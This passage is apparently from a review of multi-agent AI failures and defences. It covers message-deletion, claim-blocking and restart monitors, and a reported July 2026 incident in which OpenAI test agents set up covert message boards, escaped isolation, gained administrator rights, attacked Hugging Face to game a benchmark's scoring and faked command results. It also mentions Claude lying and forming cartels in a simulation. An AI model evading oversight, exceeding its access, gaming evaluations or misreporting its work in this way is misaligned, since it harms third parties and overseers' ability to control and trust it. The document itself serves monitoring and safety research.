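The second row is the most relevant to mutually sustained failure, because nobody planted the failure. Agents running Llama 3.3 70B exchanged maintenance and test reports before configuring a service, under a rule that audit logging had to stay on. They switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. In 61% of the violations that qualified for analysis, the messages supporting the violation were redundant, and the agents in those cases still broke the rule 93% of the time after the most necessary message was deleted. Deleting the messages the method selected, 2.7 on average, also raised the share of correct deployment decisions from 20% to 79%.

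This is good evidence that repeated claims can keep a bad decision in place and that correcting one message is often useless. However, the test ended after a single decision, before the other agents could respond, so it is unclear whether they would have repeated the claim in the next round and restored the old decision.

Chidichimo also filtered the planted conversations, analysing only the 1,670 of 2,520 in which the messages demonstrably pushed the agent towards the violation. The filter excluded 83% of the conversations in which three messages had to work together, so the results provide little evidence about that kind of failure.

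The deletions worked less well in longer conversations. With 100 messages, they reduced violations from 47% to 3%, but with 200 messages they left 21%. When three of the 200 messages repeated the same claim, the program tended to find only one of them, and the violation rate fell only from 100% to 66%. Chidichimo got better results by having a strong language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, just read the transcript and choose which messages to delete. Violations in the 200-message conversations then fell to 2% or less. In the conversations that the agents had written themselves, Astra's deletions led to the same 9% violation rate as the program's and preserved more correct decisions, but Astra deleted twice as many messages.

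Deleting messages can work even without a complete explanation of the failure. On types of task that Chidichimo hadn't used for tuning, the method found the exact set of planted messages in 65% of redundant pairs, and in 35% of cases where one message had to combine with either of two others. A firm could use such a result to stop a release, but should be careful about using it to decide which agents were responsible.

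The method also doesn't distinguish bad decisions from good ones. In the game Among Us, crew members try to vote out hidden impostors. After the deletions, agents that had voted against an innocent player still voted against some innocent player 63% of the time. Agents that had correctly voted against an impostor repeated that vote only 54% of the time, compared with 92% before.

Among the 130 wrong votes that qualified, the share cast against an impostor rose from 5% to 31%, a gain of about 34 votes. Among the 266 correct ones, the share cast against the original impostor fell by 38 percentage points, a loss of about 101 votes, though a few of these may have gone to another impostor. Applying the method to all of them would have lost more correct votes than it gained, so someone still has to judge which decisions to interrupt.

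### An alarm just before the action

Chidichimo also built an alarm that could trigger the deletions. It uses the agent's own model to calculate how likely the agent is to take the prohibited action next. It ignores cases where a single message accounts for more than half of the support by both measures, because it is meant to find decisions that depend on several messages.

When the number of alarms was capped at the actual number of violations, 98% of the alarms were correct. That number isn't known in advance, so in a more realistic test, Chidichimo set the threshold on runs with neutral instructions and applied it to runs in which agents faced incentives or pressure. Precision was 99% and recall was 81%. GPT-6 Astra, given the same messages and the rule, caught only 1% of the violations at its transferred threshold, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon caught 66% with 81% precision.

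The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two models. The alarm has access to the probabilities inside the model that is about to act, so using it is close to asking the agent what it will do. A firm that rents its agents through a provider's interface usually can't get these probabilities. The filter also misses violations that depend on a single message, which made up 17% of qualifying violations and probably explain most of the gap in recall.

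The filter helped mainly by preventing false alarms on a second task, in which agents approved requests and never broke the rule. On the logging task alone, the action's probability already gave 96% precision and recall without any filter.

The alarm comes very late because it concerns only the agent's next decision and gives no notice in earlier turns. It could stop the publisher's email but not save the work already built on a false claim.

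### Blocking claims between agents

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* acts earlier, when one agent sends a message to another. Xie and colleagues placed a program between the agents. It splits every message into single claims, compares each with a record of confirmed ones, and lets through those that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program holds back the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it drops that claim and sends the rest, so the agents don't wait for ever.

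Most new claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The program has three modes for handling these claims. In Speed mode, it forwards them with a note that they are unverified. In Balanced mode, it checks those from agents in central roles, and in Strict mode it checks them all, using a language model and a collection of reference facts that the researchers built.

Xie and colleagues tested three frameworks, MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and planted a false claim in each run. Some claims came with an appeal to authority or a fake security warning. The researchers compared their program with three other defences. In the first, each agent reviewed its own messages. The second, an existing guard called AGrail, checked whole messages. The third checked which agent was allowed to act next. The table gives averages. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes,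 and most providers charge by the token.

| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Usable results free of it | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Check on who acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim blocking, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim blocking, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
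| Claim blocking, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail and the check on who acts next look effective in the first column mostly because they kept the work from getting done. Speed achieves most of the benefit. Strict gains another five points but uses almost three times as many tokens, which may be worthwhile for a bank transfer but hardly for a draft.

The modes were less effective in LangGraph, where a supervisor directs the other agents, than the averages suggest. All three kept the fake security warning out of only 77% of results. For the appeal to authority, Speed's rate was 58%.

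The researchers also switched off parts of the program in turn. Detection by itself made almost no difference. When the program checked claims but didn't block them, 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and it used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended system.

The paper's contagion model helps to explain why a defence that works most of the time can still fail. In groups without a central agent, even two agents that read each other were at almost 15 times the threshold above which the claim spreads. A defence would therefore have to prevent more than 93% of adoptions for the claim to die out, unless it also made agents drop the claim faster. Halving the adoption rate would only slow the spread.

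The program depends on having something to check claims against. In the invented release, it could block the claim that "the tests cover this version" if the record listed the version tested, but no record can show whether a design is good. Every run in the comparison contained a planted error, so the results don't show how often the program would delay a sound release.

### Starting the conversation again

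Discarding a conversation is sometimes easier than finding what is wrong with it. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tried discarding conversations in a detective game. One agent knows what the culprit looks like, and the other can see the ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent names somebody, which ends the game. By "rogue" the researchers mean an agent whose confusion could ruin the game for both, not a malicious one.

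Their monitor doesn't read the messages. Whenever an agent mentions a suspect, it looks at the probabilities the language model gave to the possible next tokens, and calculates measures of uncertainty such as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is 1 bit if a model gives two options equal probability, and about 0.29 bits if it gives them 95% and 5%. A simple classifier trained on won and lost games estimates the chance of winning from such measures and the number of turns so far. If the estimate is too low, the program clears the conversation and restarts the game.

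With Qwen2.5-72B, the results were as follows.

| Method | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Best comparison method | 62.5% | 34.3 |
| Redo only the uncertain agent's step | 56.6% | 20.1 |
| Restart, using the least accurate monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Restart, at most once per agent | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Restart, at most twice per agent | 72.2% | 42.5 |

Restarting the conversation helped, but correcting one agent didn't. The false information stayed in the shared conversation, and the agent read it again. Barbi and colleagues examined 50 alarms by hand. In nearly half, an agent had stated something incorrect. They found nothing wrong in 12, so about a quarter of the alarms may have been false.

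The gains varied with the model and the version of the game. A single restart per agent added 4 to 11 points in the main experiments, and the largest gain with two restarts was 17.4 points. Runs with restarts took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns.

Why did false alarms do so little damage here? Suppose a game succeeds with probability s, the monitor raises an alarm in a share a of losing games and a share f of winning games, and a restarted game is as likely to succeed as any other. The restart then rescues a·s of the losing games and spoils f·(1 − s) of the winning ones. Putting these rates into the formula, with p = 1 − s, gives

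Δ = (1 − s)·a·s − s·f·(1 − s) = s(1 − s)(a − f)

A complete restart therefore helps whenever the monitor raises alarms more often in losing games than in winning ones, whatever the failure rate. With s = 0.6, a = 0.7 and f = 0.3, the gain is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 9.6 percentage points. Such a monitor would be quite poor, but it would produce a gain close to the one the researchers found.

The comparison has to hold within the same task. A monitor that only detects difficult tasks will raise as many alarms when the agents are about to solve one as when they are about to fail, so restarting does not improve the success rate. The possible gain is also tiny for agents that almost always succeed. At s = 0.98, even a perfect monitor adds less than two percentage points.

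Barbi and colleagues also tested GovSim, in which agents share a fishing ground and the remaining stock doubles each round, up to a limit. Caught fish can't be put back, so the monitor couldn't restart the task and only made the agents repeat their last discussion. With the older model Qwen1.5-110B, the fish stock survived in 55% of games, up from 35% without the monitor. But with only 20 games, that is a difference of four and could easily be chance. GPT-4o kept the stock alive in every game with or without the monitor, and its fishing efficiency rose by an amount within the margin of error.

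### Why the results differ

The four studies tested interventions on runs with very different failure rates. Chidichimo's main tests started from decisions that were already violations, and Xie and colleagues planted an error in every run. Both sets of figures are essentially recovery rates, because there were hardly any sound runs that an intervention could make fail. Vasudev and colleagues included all runs, and most of those on HotPotQA would have succeeded without intervention. Part of the contrast between "93% to 6%" and a loss of 30 points therefore comes from which runs each study included.

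A high recovery rate and few false alarms could make an intervention worthwhile even where failure is rare. Chidichimo's figures imply that the alarm went off falsely in about three of 2,400 sound decisions. If the alarm and the deletions worked as well together as they did separately, they would rescue roughly 74% of violations, and the break-even failure rate would be well under 1%. Nobody has tested them together, though, and the results from Among Us suggest they wouldn't do as well where right and wrong decisions rest on similar evidence.

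The studies also differ in whether the intervention removed the cause of the failure. A general warning leaves the cause in place and gives the agent a new reason to doubt itself, even when it is right. Vasudev and colleagues' rollback removed only the latest action, which often wasn't the problem. In the other three studies, the interventions that worked removed false information from what the agents would read next, while deleting messages at random or redoing one agent's step mostly failed. On ALFWorld, however, the warning did about as well as the rollback. The agent failed nine times in ten there, so there were few successful runs for a warning to disrupt.

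Finally, some kinds of work are easier to undo than others. Restarting a detective game loses only time, and a blocked message never reaches its reader. In longer projects, later work builds on earlier errors. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a software project, agents had worked from the false claim for an average of one round, compared with 3.9 rounds when the intervention came at the sixth step. These figures measure how much work there is to redo, not whether a late correction is less likely to succeed. But if the firm responds to a warning by starting over, a later false alarm wastes more work.

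The firm cannot undo the email to customers with a restart or a second attempt, so it can only hold the email until somebody has checked the test record. None of the four studies tested such a hold before an irreversible action.

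## What real incidents show about signs seen and missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The first signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier, and some OpenAI staff had seen them.

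Two reports of 26 August describe what happened. OpenAI's technical report presents the company's own investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report focuses on what the agents did and why. OpenAI gave the three researchers the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

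### Two months of signs

The agents could install software from an internal server. On 8 May, during training, one agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through the server, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a different file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. The agents all used the same login, so they could build this message board without breaking into anything.

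| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes | No response reported |
| 26 May | Got online through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent use the board and saw forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | An alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
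| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff took it offline, closed known security holes, replaced it and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Got online again and set up new boards | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

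The agents had been leaving each other notes for 60 days when they first broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had seen some of this activity more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, two weeks before it, responders correctly worked out that agents were using a server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but nobody stopped the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

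Staff acted on 5 July, but they treated the problem as a compromised server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The company had the facts but hadn't put them together, like the scheduling agents in Chugh and colleagues' experiment.

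The replacement server contained none of the old messages. Within three days, agents had set up new boards, this time by writing messages into folder names.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but didn't know which model was behind the attack. A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert there on 19 July. OpenAI staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored.

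By then the attack on Hugging Face was long over. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest of the agents the next day.

### Common causes and mutual influence

Similar agents may each have arrived at this behaviour separately, or they may have kept each other going. There is good evidence for both.

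The agent that founded the main board didn't know that other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier. The agents had the same reason to look for help. Most of them were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, but tasks from this group make up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

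Training was another common cause. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, including by improvising channels to contact other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. Replacing the server deleted the messages but did not change what the model had learned.

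Anderson describes similar behaviour in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs and used accounts that other agents had created. This suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's models, though Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work together in a similar way to OpenAI.

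Once agents had found the board, they clearly influenced each other. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without seeing the first mailbox, and this time the idea spread. One agent inspected another agent's mailbox seven minutes after it appeared, and its reasoning shows that it decided to copy the convention.

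The attack also spread through the board. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, and others reproduced the method and shared it. Participation among the agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The newcomers were using methods and credentials that others had posted, so they probably didn't each discover the attack separately.

But the board was less persuasive than the 90% figure implies. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 of them used it. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that joined the attack were probably more receptive than the rest.

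Most of them also had their own reasons. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their work, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

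Agents that sacrificed their own tasks provide the best evidence of mutual influence. Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of any agent that tried them, but would give the others useful information. One agent had promised to disable the program it was supposed to attack, then tried to put this off for two hours. Another told it to keep its promise because its own score was already lost and the result would "save hundreds". The first agent then concluded in its reasoning that it should go ahead. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do so.

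Agents could also affect agents that started later. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found code and key material that earlier agents had left on the server, and used it to regain administrator access. As with the status file in the invented release, stopping the earlier agents without removing their files would not have been enough.

Agents with the same training and the same impossible tasks probably started trying to cheat independently. Contact between them then turned their many separate attempts into an organised attack.

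### A false belief shared by hundreds

Within hours of founding the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answers that ExploitGym would accept. They didn't submit them, because they believed a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. But OpenAI ran no such check, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers.

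Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, since many of them hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked. This large-scale false consensus shows that agents can cooperate effectively for days on the basis of a mistake.

Conformity may not have been the main cause. The agents were told in their instructions that other approaches would fail, and agents had read about such a check in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so each could have reached the same conclusion alone. The belief was also hard to test because an agent stops running once it submits. Some agents left scripts to report back to the board after that point. One script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring, but this didn't show whether anything would read the transcripts.

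The agents did correct some claims they could check. For example, several predicted when their computing environments would next reset, and others pointed out when those predictions failed. As in the debates Pitre and colleagues studied, access to evidence seems to have mattered more than the number of agents discussing the question.

### What a reproduction can show

Investigators could not rerun the incident with one condition changed, so in September, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, instead rebuilt four steps of it in a simplified environment. They tested whether publicly available models would write files to a shared server without permission, ask other agents for help, share ways around the restrictions, and use such methods to reach an outside system. They ran each step 64 times.

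The first step was easy to reproduce. GLM 5.2, one of the models tested, tried to get online through the server in all 64 runs and left test files there in seven. In the last step, models also hacked systems outside their task at very high rates. Models asked other agents for help much less often, but these requests became much more common when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt to tell the model it had been trained to collaborate effectively with other agents.

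This comparison supports OpenAI's suspicion that training agents to work together made unauthorised contact more likely. The support is only indirect, because a sentence in a prompt is not the same as training. The model may also have taken the sentence as permission to contact others.

How often a model reasons about other agents can change a lot between versions. In the step about sharing methods, GLM 5.2 did so only 2% of the time, while GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time and often went on to share what it had found. A firm that updates its model would therefore have to repeat its tests.

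The study can't show whether agents kept each other going, because each run contained only one real agent, and a program wrote the notes that appeared to come from others. The researchers also prepared the starting situation for every step, so no run led from the first note to a break-in. They had to guess which notes the original agents had seen, and they say the rate of requests for help depends strongly on these notes. Their results show that ordinary models can take each step under suitable conditions, but not which conditions caused the real incident.

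A low rate in such a test is not very reassuring either. If one agent in 1,000 would start a message board, the chance of seeing this at least once in 64 test runs is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%. With 10,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one starts a board is over 99.99%, and the others then only have to find it.

Slocum and colleagues also had an AI auditor invent test scenarios from short descriptions of the four behaviours. It produced all four, and letting it learn from earlier attempts cut the computing power needed for the hardest one by a factor of 2.2. But they took the descriptions from the incident, and they acknowledge that standard tests don't measure most of these behaviours and that their own manual reproduction succeeded only because they knew what to look for.

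### Lessons for monitoring and training

In an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that similar agents can all go wrong at once when they meet the same situation. He therefore recommends that a monitor run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family.

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack, had too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, the analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose, but they couldn't rule it out.

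Anderson also expects groups of rogue agents to become more ambitious, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so have more reason to recruit others, and because clean-ups will tend to leave the most persistent groups. He admits that the evidence from the incident is mixed, since the agents remained focused on cheating in their tests. The message board did return after one clean-up, but one case is too few to establish a trend.

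His warning about training is better supported. Teaching agents to cooperate may make them too willing to follow a group, but teaching them to resist others is also risky. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and to run a business, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in a simulated market. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out. In another Anthropic experiment, agents assigned to convert the same code into different programming languages often ended up sabotaging each other. Making agents less cooperative could therefore replace one kind of misalignment between them with another.

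### Problems caught early

The agents did stop one harmful plan before carrying it out. An agent had found a way to send emails and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this would be manipulating a real person, so it described the plan on the board and asked the others to approve or veto it. Another agent considered its ethics, and the agents didn't pursue it.

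This worked because the agent announced its plan and waited for an answer. In another case, an agent proposed a risky action and went ahead after about 40 seconds, which gave the others too little time to object.

One agent recognised an upload to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of it, but the group continued the attack. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report the others or stop them.

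Successful early detection is probably more common than published cases suggest. If OpenAI had ended the run on 27 June and nothing else had happened, the only trace might have been an internal note about unusual network traffic. No victim would have announced a break-in, and OpenAI would have had little reason to invite outside investigators. Ending the run would also have been hard to recognise as a success, since nobody would have known what the agents were going to do. Published incidents can't show how often early detection works because they leave out such successes, as well as failures that nobody has noticed.

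### Hindsight and missing evidence

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack unless OpenAI had also changed the tasks, the model or the agents' access to a shared server. When OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July, they resumed the same behaviour within days. Without a comparison run, nobody can tell which of those three changes would have been enough.

The signs also look clearer now than they did at the time. A note asking for a missing file must have seemed harmless in May. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar oddities its staff saw in runs that ended well, so outsiders can't calculate a false-alarm rate. Boettiger and Hastings found the same bias in studies of collapsed populations.

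OpenAI claims that its present monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often stated their intentions openly. But OpenAI is assessing its own system on an incident it had already studied, and it reports no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would have achieved little if staff had again decided to let the run continue, so OpenAI's new response rule may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

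A monitor also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements may refer to different runs or different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

The human side of the incident is the least certain part of the reports. OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation and could remove non-public information from the result. OpenAI's own response was outside the agreed scope, so the account of what staff knew and when comes only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief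 independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of their report on the forum LessWrong, demanded the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

Even with more access, some questions would be hard to answer. Chidichimo, whose method traces decisions back to messages, notes that the volume of communication made it difficult to work out which agents were responsible. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
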